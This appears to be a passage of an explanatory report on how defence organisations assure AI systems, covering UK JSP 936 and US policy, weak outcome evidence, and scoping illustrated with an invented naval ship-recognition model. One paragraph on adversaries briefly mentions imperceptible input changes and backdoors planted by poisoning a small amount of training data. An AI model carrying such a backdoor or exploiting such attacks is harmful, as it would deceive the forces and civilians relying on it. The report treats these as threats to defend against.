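# Assurance of AI in defence organisations: promising practices and their shortcomings

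## What assurance means in a defence organisation

Assurance is the work of producing, communicating and checking justified confidence that a system meets stated requirements in its intended use. Defence organisations have long done this work for aircraft, ships and conventional software. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes it harder because much of an AI system's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from rules that an engineer wrote and can inspect.

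A supplier might offer a naval commander a ship-recognition model, which names the class of vessel in a drone image, and quote an accuracy of 94 per cent. The commander can conclude little from that figure. For example, the academic system in *IFShip* (2024) scored 94.02 per cent on one set of test images, but only after excluding those it classified as unsuitable. On a second set, from which it excluded no images, all the models compared had poor overall accuracy, and the models other than IFShip did well only on easy categories such as container ships and yachts.

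So the commander has to ask which ships the test images showed, from what height and in what weather. Fog, rain and low visibility make ships harder to classify, as does the similarity between many ships, according to *Domain Adaptation from Generated Multi-Weather Images for Unsupervised Maritime Object Classification* (2025). The commander also needs to know how many images the model left unclassified and what the watch officer should do with them, whether the model mistakes warships for freighters or freighters for warships, and whether an enemy crew could fool it with paint and canvas. Finally, the commander should ask whether anyone other than the supplier has checked the answers, and whether they will still hold after the next software update. Asking these questions doesn't require knowing how to build a model. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026), a guide for military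 decision-makers, also distinguishes between building AI and using it wisely.

The evidence needed also depends on the task. The same evidence might justify using the model to sort a day's harbour photographs for an analyst, but fall far short of justifying its use to pick out targets.

### The basic terms

Testing is one source of material for assurance, though people often take it for the whole. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates testing from evaluation most clearly. Testing generates data about how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. For example, running five thousand harbour images through the ship model is a test, and concluding that it misses too many fast attack craft for escort duty is an evaluation. Usage varies a little, and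 Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from the UK's defence research laboratory, keeps "test" for a pass-or-fail check of a single function.

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the user's need. A model that identifies forty classes of vessel, as specified, passes verification but fails validation if the commander needed to know whether a fishing boat carries weapons.

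A claim is a statement that must hold for the system to be acceptable for a given use. Evidence is any observation of the system that bears on the claim. The argument explains why evidence gathered under particular conditions supports a claim about the system in service, and an assurance case is a document that joins all three. Richard and colleagues are most worried about cases that have claims and evidence but a bad argument, because the result looks like assurance. For example, a supplier might test on Mediterranean summer imagery while the navy claims good performance in a North Atlantic winter. Both documents may be in order, but nobody has written down why the summer results should hold in winter. Assessors use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

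American usage differs slightly. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025, from the US Department of Defense and two research organisations that work with it) uses "assurance" for the grounds for confidence and "assurance process" for the work of establishing them. It makes the same top-level claim for every system: within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. The claim applies only within that scope, usually called the operating envelope, which is the set of missions, environments, inputs and permissions for which assessors have examined the system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) calls it the operational design domain, and warns that nobody can expect reliable behaviour outside it or guarantee error-free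 behaviour inside it.

Assurance is not a guarantee. Dstl wants assessors to try to make the system misbehave, and says that if they find no negative evidence, they probably have not looked hard enough.

The fielding decision is a responsible authority's decision to put a system into operational use. The authority, which usually sits outside the test organisation, weighs the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule. It may still approve a system when the evidence is thin, because delay can also do harm. Dstl describes the errors of using a system too soon, while it is still unsafe, and using it too late, when the opportunity has gone.

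### Model, agent and deployed system

Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels that the evidence can be about. The model is the trained AI itself. An agent is a model with tools, memory and a goal, which chooses and carries out a series of actions. The deployed system comprises the models or agents, their operators and the organisation around them.

The commander's ship recogniser is a model. It becomes part of an agent when it is connected to software that decides which drone to send for a second look, remembers earlier sightings and updates the map of the surrounding sea. The system the navy fields includes that agent, the map and the watch officer who has to read it alongside four other screens. According to Richard and colleagues, the US Department of War launched "Agent Network" in June 2026, an agent-based capability meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously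 and present commanders with options.

Good test results for a model do not show that an agent built on it is reliable. Suppose a model makes the right decision 98 times in 100, and an agent chains twenty such decisions together. If the errors were independent, the whole chain would be free of mistakes only about two times in three (0.98 to the twentieth power is roughly 0.67). But the errors are not independent, because each output becomes the next input and an early error changes the input to every later step. Testers therefore cannot rely on the two-in-three figure and have to run entire chains many times.

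Memory causes a different problem. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent maintains the shared picture for a maritime task group across changes of watch. The relieving officer inherits the agent's earlier inferences mixed with real observations and cannot tell them apart. Nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a retest, yet the agent no longer behaves as it did in testing.

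The people who use the agent also affect how the deployed system performs. Richard and colleagues cite human-factors research in which more automation improved routine performance and often lowered workload, but operators lost awareness of the situation and recovered less well when the automation failed. Testing the agent alone cannot reveal this effect. A high approval rate is also weak evidence, because an officer who accepts nearly every recommendation may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading the recommendations.

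A system can be acceptable even when the evidence about one of its components is weak. Dstl describes a simple monitor, written in conventional software, that replaces a failed output with a default value, so that less evidence is needed about the AI component. JSP 936 accepts that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall result remains safe and lawful. But changes that look trivial can matter. For example, the onboard computer may store numbers less precisely than the one used for training. Dstl advises retesting whenever the data, the algorithm or the hardware changes.

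Richard and colleagues infer most of their conclusions about agents from how agents work, and they report no experiments under command-and-control conditions. Their reasoning about chained steps and memory is hard to dispute, but how large the effects are in a real operations room is unknown.

### Who knows what

No single party can answer all of the commander's questions. The usual division of knowledge and control looks roughly like this:

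| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How it built and trained the model, on which data, with which known faults | Access to model, data and algorithms, unless the contract says otherwise |
| Programme team | The requirement, budget and schedule | The contract, and the evidence it demands |
| Testers | How the system behaved under the conditions they set | Test design and the data they hold back for independent checks |
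| Legal reviewers | What national and international law requires of the intended use | Legal advice, from the start of the project onwards |
| Safety and security authorities | Hazards, threats and known weaknesses | Their own reviews and the conditions they attach |
| Operators | How people really use the system, tired and in a hurry | Daily reliance, overrides and fault reports |
| Fielding authority | The operational need, and the remaining risk as others report it | The decision to use, restrict or withdraw |
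| Allies | Their own systems, data and national rules | What they share, and on what terms |

Suppliers know their AI models but often don't know the military setting where they will be used. JSP 936 notes that many AI suppliers are new to defence, and that ministry teams may have to set up extra assurance capabilities to fill gaps in the evidence. According to techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, a summary of research by Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), information asymmetries limit the supply of assurance in the sector, while barriers to sharing information limit demand for it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* describes one response, a common framework that suppliers and national security customers can use to discuss a system's risks.

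Divisions within the defence organisation may do as much damage. In a hypothetical example from Kapusta and colleagues, a penetration-testing team checks a robot's software for familiar weaknesses but never tries subtly altered sensor data. A safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable but does not know that such data could cause a dangerous manoeuvre. Each office passes the robot within its own remit, and the flaw remains because neither is responsible for finding it. Differences in vocabulary make this worse, since security staff speak of threats and exploits while safety engineers speak of hazards and mishaps, and they may be describing the same event.

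As one remedy, Britain's JSP 936 requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who answers for the organisation's compliance with the directive. All of them have now done so, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When British forces use an ally's AI, the RAISO *must* be satisfied that it meets UK policy. When Britain shares its own AI with an ally, the RAISO *should* be satisfied, "as far as possible", that the ally will use it in line with that policy. The directive uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice.

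### What sets defence apart

Hospitals and car makers face many of these problems too, but defence organisations must also deal with an opponent. Bad weather degrades a ship recogniser by chance, whereas an enemy does so deliberately and tries again if the first attempt fails. Dstl describes changes to an input, too small for a person to notice, that produce a wrong output, and backdoors that an attacker can plant by altering a small amount of training data. Test results are a fair guide to future performance only if future inputs resemble the test sample, and an enemy chooses inputs that do not. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that existing civilian certification frameworks suit deterministic systems, and that both adversaries and unfamiliar operating conditions can undermine an assurance argument that rests on testing alone.

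Data from combat are scarce as well. Navies have many pictures of container ships but few of hostile frigates running dark. JSP 936 suggests giving rare classes extra weight in the training data. It also permits synthetic images, but warns that an AI may rely on features in them that a human would ignore. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, acknowledges that neither live trials nor isolated simulations can usefully represent advanced enemy systems, and that satellite surveillance now persistently undermines the security of real-world testing.

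Secrecy also limits who can check the work. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data is classified at least as highly as that data, so a supplier's best engineers may lack the clearance to examine the failures of a model they helped to build. Outsiders face the same restriction. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps they identify, so a practice missing from the public record may still be in use.

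Civil safety engineering treats harm to people as a failure, but weapons are designed to cause it. JSP 936 therefore separates harmful effects from intended military effects, and says users should show that the benefit of the AI outweighs its wider negative impacts. Calling a targeting aid "safe" means little without specifying for whom, which the law of armed conflict partly determines. Fallback behaviour is also harder to design. Many of Dstl's civilian examples can become safe by stopping, but a warship under missile attack cannot. JSP 936 tells teams to consider whether a system should fail safe or keep operating.

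War also changes how much risk is worth taking. According to DSEI, Andrew Caldwell, who heads research, development, test and evaluation at the UK ministry, told a workshop at its arms fair that the war in Ukraine shows "you might have weeks or months" to bring a technology into service. A commander who would refuse the ship recogniser in peacetime might sensibly accept it when the alternative is an exhausted lookout, and JSP 936 allows assessors to argue that an AI is no riskier than the person or system it replaces. Urgency can change the decision to field a system, but it doesn't change the evidence and so shouldn't make the evaluation more favourable.

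### The governing policies

JSP 936, published in November 2024, is the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI. It takes five ethical principles from a 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. *Human-centricity* means assessing a system's good and bad effects on people over its whole life. *Responsibility* means that identifiable humans answer for the system's outcomes and have defined means of control. *Understanding* means that the relevant people can make appropriate sense of the system and its outputs. *Bias and harm mitigation* means that those in charge must look for unintended harms before they occur. *Reliability* means that a system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The directive turns these principles into compulsory steps, scaled to risk, but its cover note calls much of it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools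 are still in development. The directive's requirements are not evidence that projects follow these practices or that anyone has measured a benefit.

American policy is spread over several documents. The Department of Defense adopted its AI Ethical Principles in 2020. Under its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, quoted in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a system used correctly should reliably perform its intended job well and just as reliably avoid unwanted behaviour. The central text for weapons is Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in a comparison with British policy on The Cove, an Australian Army website. The British policy, JSP 936, instead uses the phrase "meaningful human control", exercised through human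 involvement that suits the context. The American texts may soon change, since the government's 2025 AI Action Plan requires the department and other agencies to refine the department's responsible-AI frameworks and to publish an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies.

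## What reviews of defence AI assurance have examined and found

Reviews of AI assurance in defence draw on interviews, official documents, parliamentary evidence and votes cast in a planning exercise. They broadly agree that defence organisations have long experience of testing equipment but are still learning how to assure AI. The reviews contain very little evidence on whether any particular practice makes a fielded system work better or fail less often.

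The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a review for the US Air Force, quotes a national commission's 2021 conclusion that AI would need "an entirely new type" of test and evaluation. Most later reviews examine, directly or indirectly, the progress made in developing it.

### What insiders report

The review closest to the subject is *Assuring AI-enabled uncrewed systems: identifying promising practice for defence*, which Anna Knack and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published in September 2025. Karner and colleagues, whose January 2026 study techUK summarised, say their work builds on it. They cite it on internal model and system cards (structured records of an AI model or system's purpose, performance and limits) and on the harm that errors can cause in defence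 and security, including loss of life. The citations don't describe the review's sample or method, so it can't count as separate support for either point.

Karner and colleagues reviewed government guidance and public information about the assurance market, and held 15 interviews with officials and industry suppliers between August and October 2025. The study covers national security, defence and policing, so only some of the interviews concern the armed forces.

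Their sharpest contrast is between the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. One interviewee thought the national security sector generally did assurance well. Its organisations took up AI early, when few outside firms sold assurance, and built their own question sets, model cards and ethics panels. Defence is much larger, has more fragmented governance, and is short of AI expertise and secure computing. One interviewee said people there saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem".

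Interviewees credited defence with "pockets of excellence" in assessing the safety, performance and legality of technical capabilities in general, but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "in an exploratory phase". According to the footnotes, "pockets of excellence" comes from a single interview and "nascent" from a single focus group, which is little evidence for judging a whole ministry. Still, officials who call their own organisation immature are probably more believable than officials who call it good, unless they are also asking for more money.

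The Turing studies overlap, too. Knack is an author of both the 2025 and 2026 studies, and Karner and colleagues take their definition of assurance from The Alan Turing Institute's 2024 study of third-party AI, by Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald. The three studies belong to one developing line of research, so their agreement shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

### What the published documents contain

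Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on the testing, assurance or certification of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices. They counted an activity as a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at which stage of the system's life and against what criterion, so a general instruction to test thoroughly would not have qualified.

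The authors then identified eight assumptions that the methods make about the system under test, for instance that it stays the same between its test and its use, and argued that agents weaken all eight. Testers already have usable methods for some claims about agents. For others, methods exist but nobody has validated them on agents, and for the rest the authors identified no candidate method. They concluded that the documented record cannot support a broad claim that an agent-based command system will behave acceptably. Once the methods mature, it could support narrower claims, such as that the agent stays within a defined mission or that its behaviour varies from run to run by a known amount.

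The figure of 240 counts descriptions of practices, including both proposed metrics and procedures that a ministry requires. It doesn't show how many practices any programme has carried out. The authors acknowledge that public documents leave out classified work, over-represent formal frameworks and miss much of what experienced test staff know and do.

They supplemented the documents with a dozen interviews of 30 to 60 minutes in July and August 2026, choosing the interviewees through personal relationships. This is a reasonable way into a closed field, but it tends to select people who already share the interviewer's concerns. They also did not assess their own assumption that a human operator can effectively supervise the system. This omission matters because military policies rely heavily on that assumption.

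### Parliament, think tanks and auditors

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) is based on 22 written submissions and three oral sessions held in February and March 2024. Of the eleven oral witnesses, five worked for companies in the defence market, including Palantir and Anduril, and three represented the ministry. A general election interrupted the inquiry, and a new committee completed it using the evidence already collected. All of that evidence predates JSP 936.

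The committee found a "say-do gap". Ministers and senior officers described AI as transformative, but few applications had got beyond small experiments. The committee also found "pockets of excellence" in readiness to adopt AI. Despite the shared phrase, this finding does not corroborate what Karner's interviewees said about testing.

The Commons committee said almost nothing about assurance because a House of Lords committee had reported on AI in weapon systems in December 2023, and it chose not to duplicate that work. It invited no evidence on whether forces can use AI safely, reliably and accountably. Its findings are relevant to assurance mainly in an indirect way, since a ministry that has adopted few AI systems has had few chances to practise assuring them. In a later review, *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, the Washington think tank CSIS judged that none of Britain's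 recent spending and reform measures had yet created a procurement process that could deliver AI safely and as fast as operations require.

American reviews concentrate on what the Department of Defense should do next. *Safe and Effective* (2025), by Josh Wallin for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), presents its findings as eight recommendations. Four concern research and design, such as using contract terms that reveal which parts of a system use AI, so that testers aren't surprised by "hidden AI". The other four concern testing, such as providing shared simulation tools and turning principles like "equitability" into quantities that testers can assess. Each recommendation implies a gap but doesn't show how large the gap is or what harm it has caused.

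Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that Shanahan, the department's first AI chief, warned at the launch that fear of losing to China could lead the department to field systems that fail on the battlefield. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds that the department lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks (shared tasks and metrics for comparing models), especially for systems whose use is open-ended.

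GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared the department's testing policies for weapons in general, not AI specifically, with a list of leading practices. The policies that govern most weapon spending largely left those practices out, as did key planning documents for the weapon programmes GAO selected. An audit against a fixed list is stricter than interviews and its findings are harder to dispute, but the British reviews of AI assurance include nothing similar.

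### What buyers would ask for first

*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) contains the only numerical data that compare regions. The data come from a tabletop exercise that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran at five regional consultations in 2025. State delegations and selected outside experts played officials who had two months, during an escalating conflict, to buy three AI capabilities: electronic warfare equipment, a swarm of uncrewed surveillance craft, and decision-support software for commanders. For each purchase, every participant chose three of ten assurance measures. The table gives each region's first choice and its share of the votes.

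| Region | Electronic warfare | Surveillance swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Access to pre-deployment information, 20.7% | Consistent reliability, 22.7% | Consistent reliability, 20.9% |
| Asia-Pacific | Performance reviews and consistent reliability, 18.9% each | Consistent reliability, 23.9% | Disclosure of vulnerabilities, 20.0% |
| Europe and North America | Legal reviews, 23.3% | Consistent reliability, 18.8% | Digital forensics, 19.4% |
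| Latin America and the Caribbean | Consistent reliability, 29.2% | Legal reviews, 25.0% | Legal reviews, 18.5% |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Access to pre-deployment information and digital forensics, 18.2% each | Consistent reliability, 22.7% | Legal reviews, 17.6% |

"Consistent reliability" makes the supplier responsible for keeping the system reliable throughout its life. "Pre-deployment information" covers training data, test protocols and laboratory history, and "digital forensics" covers the tools and agreed duties for investigating incidents.

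Priorities depended on what was being purchased. Reliability ranked first for the swarm in four of the five regions. For decision support, support for repeated legal reviews ranged from 16.1 to 18.5 per cent across all regions, varying less than for any other popular measure. Some participants explained that such software can influence decisions to use force and thereby affect civilians.

The regional differences deserve less trust. Afina publishes shares instead of counts, and calls the results indicative of priorities, not representative of regional positions. The number of people who voted can still be roughly estimated from the shares. For electronic warfare, the smallest totals that fit the published figures are 24 votes in Latin America and the Caribbean and 30 in Europe and North America. At three votes each, that is eight and ten people, compared with about 45 in Africa. Latin America's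 29.2 per cent for reliability would then be seven votes. The decision-support figures for Europe and North America also contain an error, because they add up to only 93.4 per cent, so the first place for digital forensics is uncertain.

Afina's reading of the electronic warfare votes fits some regions much better than others. Afina sees a broadly shared emphasis on pre-deployment information, control of maintenance, and reliability. Those three measures took 53.3 per cent of the African vote but 23.3 per cent in Europe and North America, where legal reviews alone took the same share.

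Independent third-party review received few votes in most regions, and in Asia-Pacific it received none for two of the three purchases. Officials may still think it useful, since an outside audit is an obvious thing to drop when they have only three choices and a two-month deadline. The exercise shows what people would ask for under pressure, but it can't show which measures work.

### Four levels of support

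No official scale ranks assurance practices by the strength of the evidence behind them. The sorting used here has four levels.

A practice is *recommended* if experts have proposed it. Kapusta and colleagues, for example, propose a process in which a programme prepares for assurance, establishes it before fielding and maintains it in service. Non-binding official advice also belongs at this level, such as the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

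A practice is *required* if policy compels it. For example, the Ministry of Defence made appointing RAISOs compulsory in JSP 936.

A practice is *used* if an organisation has applied it to real work. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, keeps its models and their model cards in a repository called Bailo. Each card goes through a technical assessment and then a policy assessment. Karner and colleagues quote an interviewee who found this kind of documentation "incredibly helpful".

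A practice is *measured* if somebody has linked it to a measured result, such as fewer faults reaching service. The reviews contain no clear example from defence. The nearest cases measure a system rather than the practice of assuring it. At the CNAS launch, Wallin described a US research programme whose autonomous dogfighting software easily beat a human pilot in simulation. That result doesn't establish how well simulation predicts combat, which someone deciding whether to rely on simulated tests needs to know. British police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to measure the accuracy of live facial recognition, but an accuracy figure can't show whether commissioning the test prevented any wrongful stops.

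Not every practice moves through the levels in order. GCHQ reviews model cards, though there is no sign that a defence-wide rule requires it, and a rule can exist for years before a project follows it. The table gives the highest level that these sources support for each practice. Individual projects may raise some of these levels.

| Practice | Level | Source of support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
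| A senior officer answerable for AI in each organisation | Required | Ministry of Defence | An appointment alone doesn't show that any system improved |
| Model cards with technical and policy review | Used | Karner and colleagues, on GCHQ | Comes from an intelligence agency; the praise is an insider's |
| Question sets and ethics panels | Used | Karner and colleagues, on national security bodies | Rests on one interview |
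| Trials in realistic environments | Used | Karner and colleagues, on a Ministry of Defence trials unit | No results given |
| Competitive testing of suppliers' models | Used | Karner and colleagues, on the ministry's Model Arena | Hard to apply to AI built into a larger platform |
| Testing by an independent laboratory | Used | Karner and colleagues, on police facial recognition | The example lies outside defence |
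| AI-specific methods for developmental testing | Recommended | US Department of Defense | Official guidance, not evidence of use |
| Explicit assurance claims maintained through service | Recommended | Kapusta and colleagues | The framework's own designers make the case for it |
| Contract terms that disclose AI components and design | Recommended | CNAS | Suppliers may resist, and buyers need the skill to use what they get |
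| Shared, validated simulation tools | Recommended | CNAS | A flaw in a shared tool would affect every programme that used it |
| Standard safety benchmarks | Recommended | Federation of American Scientists | The US department has no enforceable set |
| Regular legal reviews written into the contract | Recommended | Afina | Support comes from votes in a fictional scenario |
| Narrow, time-limited claims about agents | Recommended | Richard and colleagues | Depends on immature methods, untested in command and control |

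The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) lists preliminary tools, including a template model card, assurance question sets and a collection of good-practice case studies, and commits the ministry to testing them on live AI projects. Those trials might produce the missing evidence of how well the tools work. But the ministry issued the tools internally, so outsiders may never see the results.

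### Why outcome evidence is rare

Defence organisations have an obvious reason to keep assurance failures secret, because a useful account of one would show an enemy what the system can't do. Even routine plans stay private. The Defence Committee noted that the Royal Navy's roadmap for adopting AI was not public, and a witness told it that the same was true of the ministry's plan for carrying out its AI strategy.

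But secrecy can't fully explain the gap, because civilian research has it too. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes pilots of an assurance framework on civilian systems, including one that allocates housing resources, followed by interviews with the people involved and with outside experts. The study examined whether the framework was usable and revealed real problems, and did not try "to establish any causal claims". That was a sensible first step, but most assurance research goes no further.

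A navy that assures its ship recogniser and then has no accidents can't tell whether assurance was the reason, because it has no second fleet using the same recogniser without the checks. Comparing a well-assured programme with a badly assured one reveals little, because they differ in many other ways, and the more careful team probably also had better engineers and more time. Karner and colleagues suggest running wargames with and without AI assurance and comparing the reviews afterwards. Wargames don't fully reproduce war, but they would provide the missing comparison without anyone having to field an unchecked weapon.

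Researchers also have few published failures to learn from, especially military ones. Richard and colleagues took their example of evaluation going wrong from OpenAI and Anthropic, two commercial AI developers that disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes in July 2026. The proposals that Afina collected include a library of cases from armed conflict and peacetime, which states and companies would submit voluntarily. Voluntary submission would probably favour successes and harmless mistakes, and readers couldn't calculate a failure rate from even an honest list of failures without knowing how many systems were in use.

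The remaining evidence is testimony from people describing their own work. The official who said national security assurance was good works in government. The companies that told Parliament the ministry should buy AI faster hoped to sell it AI. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which reports on the RAISOs' progress, is the Ministry of Defence's account of its own work. Karner's interviewees saw the same problem in suppliers, complaining that those who vouch for their own products' safety are marking their own homework. Insiders are often the only people who know what happened, and their accounts are good evidence that a practice exists and that staff can tolerate it. They are much weaker evidence that the practice prevents failures, since the person describing it may not know what would have happened without it.

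## Deciding what must be assured and how thoroughly

Before anyone gathers evidence about an AI system, somebody has to decide what the system consists of, what people will use it for and how much confidence that use requires. This is called scoping. Mistakes in scoping carry through to everything that follows, because even accurate tests can measure the wrong thing.

Scoping has seven steps: register the system, describe the use and its users, draw the system boundary, set the operating envelope, rate the risk, turn requirements into testable claims, and name an owner for each claim. Teams rarely finish them in one pass, because a hazard noticed late may force them to redraw the boundary.

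An invented example will illustrate each step. A navy plans to put a ship-recognition model on a small, unarmed, uncrewed vessel that patrols the approaches to a strait. The model labels each ship in the vessel's camera images as merchant, fishing, warship or unknown. An operator ashore sees the image and the label, accepts or corrects the label, and sends a contact report to fleet headquarters.

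### Registering the system

An organisation can't assure AI that it doesn't know it has, but deciding what counts as AI is difficult. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 describes AI broadly as machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and its chart of typical techniques runs from large language models to linear regression, a statistical method that predates computers. Taken literally, this would cover many spreadsheets. The directive therefore ties its scope to existing risk management, and in particular to things the ministry develops or buys to meet a specific defence need.

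Its examples of what is in scope include:

- software that recognises objects for intelligence and surveillance
- reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in command and control or autonomous systems
- language models in human resources applications
- decision support, such as planning logistics or dividing tasks between crewed and uncrewed units.

Public search engines and predictive text on commercial messaging services are out of scope. Common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot are also out of scope, but only "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low".

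The ship model is clearly in scope. The exemption for office tools is harder to apply because it depends on how people use the output. An assistant is exempt when it tidies meeting minutes, but probably not when it drafts a threat assessment. Users remain responsible for checking the output of exempt tools.

The duty to comply begins as soon as anyone identifies AI as a possible solution. Older systems should comply as far as possible, and where they can't, the team must assess and manage the extra risk. Every project must identify its organisation's RAISO.

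The Ministry of Defence's 2025 report on these officers lists 17 organisations that have one. The ministry says most of these organisations have a strong understanding of the AI they use, and that the officers are building on existing governance tools to track it. It doesn't say how many systems they have found.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Department of Defense reported 378 AI use cases, or specific scenarios in which AI is used, as of February 2026. This figure excludes any that went unreported. A register of uses is more helpful for assurance than a register of models, because one model may serve several uses with very different consequences.

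### Describing the use and drawing the boundary

Under JSP 936, a team must identify everyone who interacts with the system or is affected by it, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess the effects on each group. If the system has several modes or levels of autonomy, the team must repeat the analysis for each. For the uncrewed vessel, the list includes the operator, the maintainers, the headquarters staff who read the reports, and the crews of fishing boats in the strait, who could be boarded if the system mislabels their boats.

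The directive also says that when AI advises an operator, the team should identify the operator's other sources of information, which helps show how much influence the AI has. An operator who can compare the label with radar and with the identity signals that merchant ships broadcast is much better placed than one who has only the label. Kapusta and colleagues also want teams to document foreseeable misuse. For instance, busy headquarters staff might start treating "merchant" as permission to ignore a ship.

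The boundary determines which parts the assessors must examine together. In the example, it encloses the cameras, the onboard computer, the model, the satellite link, the screen and the operator. The headquarters map lies outside it, so the team has to specify what information crosses the boundary. Here that is a contact report with the label, a record of whether the operator changed it, and a notice that AI produced it. The notice is included because JSP 936 requires products made with AI to be identified as such.

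### Setting the operating envelope

JSP 936 requires teams to define the operating context and limit the system's behaviour so they can better quantify the risks. The limits may concern place, time or function. The navy in the example might propose using the model only in the approaches to the strait, in daylight, with visibility of at least four kilometres, and on ships between 500 metres and three kilometres away. It might allow the model's labels in contact reports but forbid using them to choose targets.

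At this stage the envelope is only a proposal. JSP 936 defines the approved envelope as the environment in which the AI has *demonstrated* acceptable performance, so if the system performs poorly at three kilometres, the envelope should shrink to two. Teams must also demonstrate that the system behaves safely when inputs fall outside the envelope. In fog, for example, the screen might show no label, because users couldn't tell a guess from a reliable label.

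The directive requires extra work for robotic and autonomous systems bought from the civil sector. Teams must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the makers designed for and those the forces will meet, and test how much it reduces performance. For example, a harbour authority's ship recogniser will have been trained on vessels that had no reason to disguise themselves, so it may perform worse on vessels that do.

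An operating envelope is easiest to justify when the model does not change. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) recommends that early uses of machine learning in aircraft use models that stay fixed after integration and operate within a defined envelope. It adds that good system design can make the AI less critical. Agents are harder to assure because, as Richard and colleagues argue, engineers may be unable to specify an agent's behaviour, inputs and connections in advance.

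### Finding and rating the risks

A team has to find the risks before it can rate them. Kainos, an IT company, described one way to do this in a case study published in September 2024, two months before JSP 936. Kainos was working with Dstl on a programme of rapid AI experiments for the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's hub for AI expertise. A data ethicist guided the project teams, which included data scientists, user researchers, software architects, testers and business analysts, as they held workshops with the ministry's subject experts.

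For each proposed use, workshop participants worked through the ministry's five ethical principles and listed possible benefits, possible harms and ways to reduce those harms. They considered accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and use in settings the designers had not intended. The teams then reviewed the suggested measures and added some to their project plans. Some became model cards or plain explanations of the data, and others influenced the test strategy or the points at which a human would step in. The teams held the workshops at the start of development and returned to them at later stages.

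The method makes sense, because a user researcher and a data scientist will worry about different things, and discussing all five principles together exposes conflicts between them. The case study shows that defence projects have used it. But this is the supplier's own account, and it names no system and reports no measured results, so it can't show whether the workshops caught harms that an ordinary project review would have missed. Kainos does acknowledge one limit, which is that teams must revisit the work as they add uses, including when the system is built into an unforeseen larger product.

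Once a British team has identified the risks, JSP 936 requires it to give each use an overall rating based on impact and likelihood. The rating determines who must approve the use.

| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-wide oversight, for example by the committees that approve joint requirements and investments |
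| Moderate or minor | The major defence organisation concerned, which may delegate to its normal business processes |

Although the directive calls this an *ethical* risk rating, the principles behind it include reliability and security, so technical failures count too. The rating does not depend on cost, so a system may have to go to ministers even if it falls below the usual financial thresholds for approval. For components rated major or above, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology. AI in "kinetic effects" (broadly, the use of physical force) and in novel or contentious applications receives special attention. When the risk warrants top-level ownership, the project must go to the ministry's AI policy unit. If the uncertainty about assurance is too great, the ministry must not adopt AI.

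The rating is based on residual risk, which JSP 936 defines as the severity that remains if the controls are in place and working as intended. This is a weakness early in a project. The main control in the example is the operator, who is supposed to catch wrong labels. If the team assumes that operators will do so, it may rate the risk as moderate, and the navy can approve the system itself. If operators actually accept nearly every label, the risk may be major, and the wrong authority will have approved the system. JSP 936 requires risk management throughout the system's life, and reassessment when a material change to a project's scope or outputs alters its risk profile. A cautious team would also record the rating without the operator's check, and revise the official rating when it has evidence that the check works.

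Part 1 of the directive doesn't define the levels of impact or likelihood. It leaves the method to Part 2. *Supporting Resources*, a card from a training pack on defence AI ethics, lists Part 2 as the Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit. Another card, *The UK's AI Principles*, refers newcomers to a library of concerns and remedies from earlier projects, then to a five-question primer in Part 2. The library may not be open to the public. If so, outsiders could not easily check whether two organisations treat the same system alike.

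### Writing claims and naming their owners

In conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and back again. JSP 936 acknowledges that machine learning often breaks this traceability. The team must instead show that the training method and the data together meet the intent of the requirement, which takes claims precise enough for a test to disprove.

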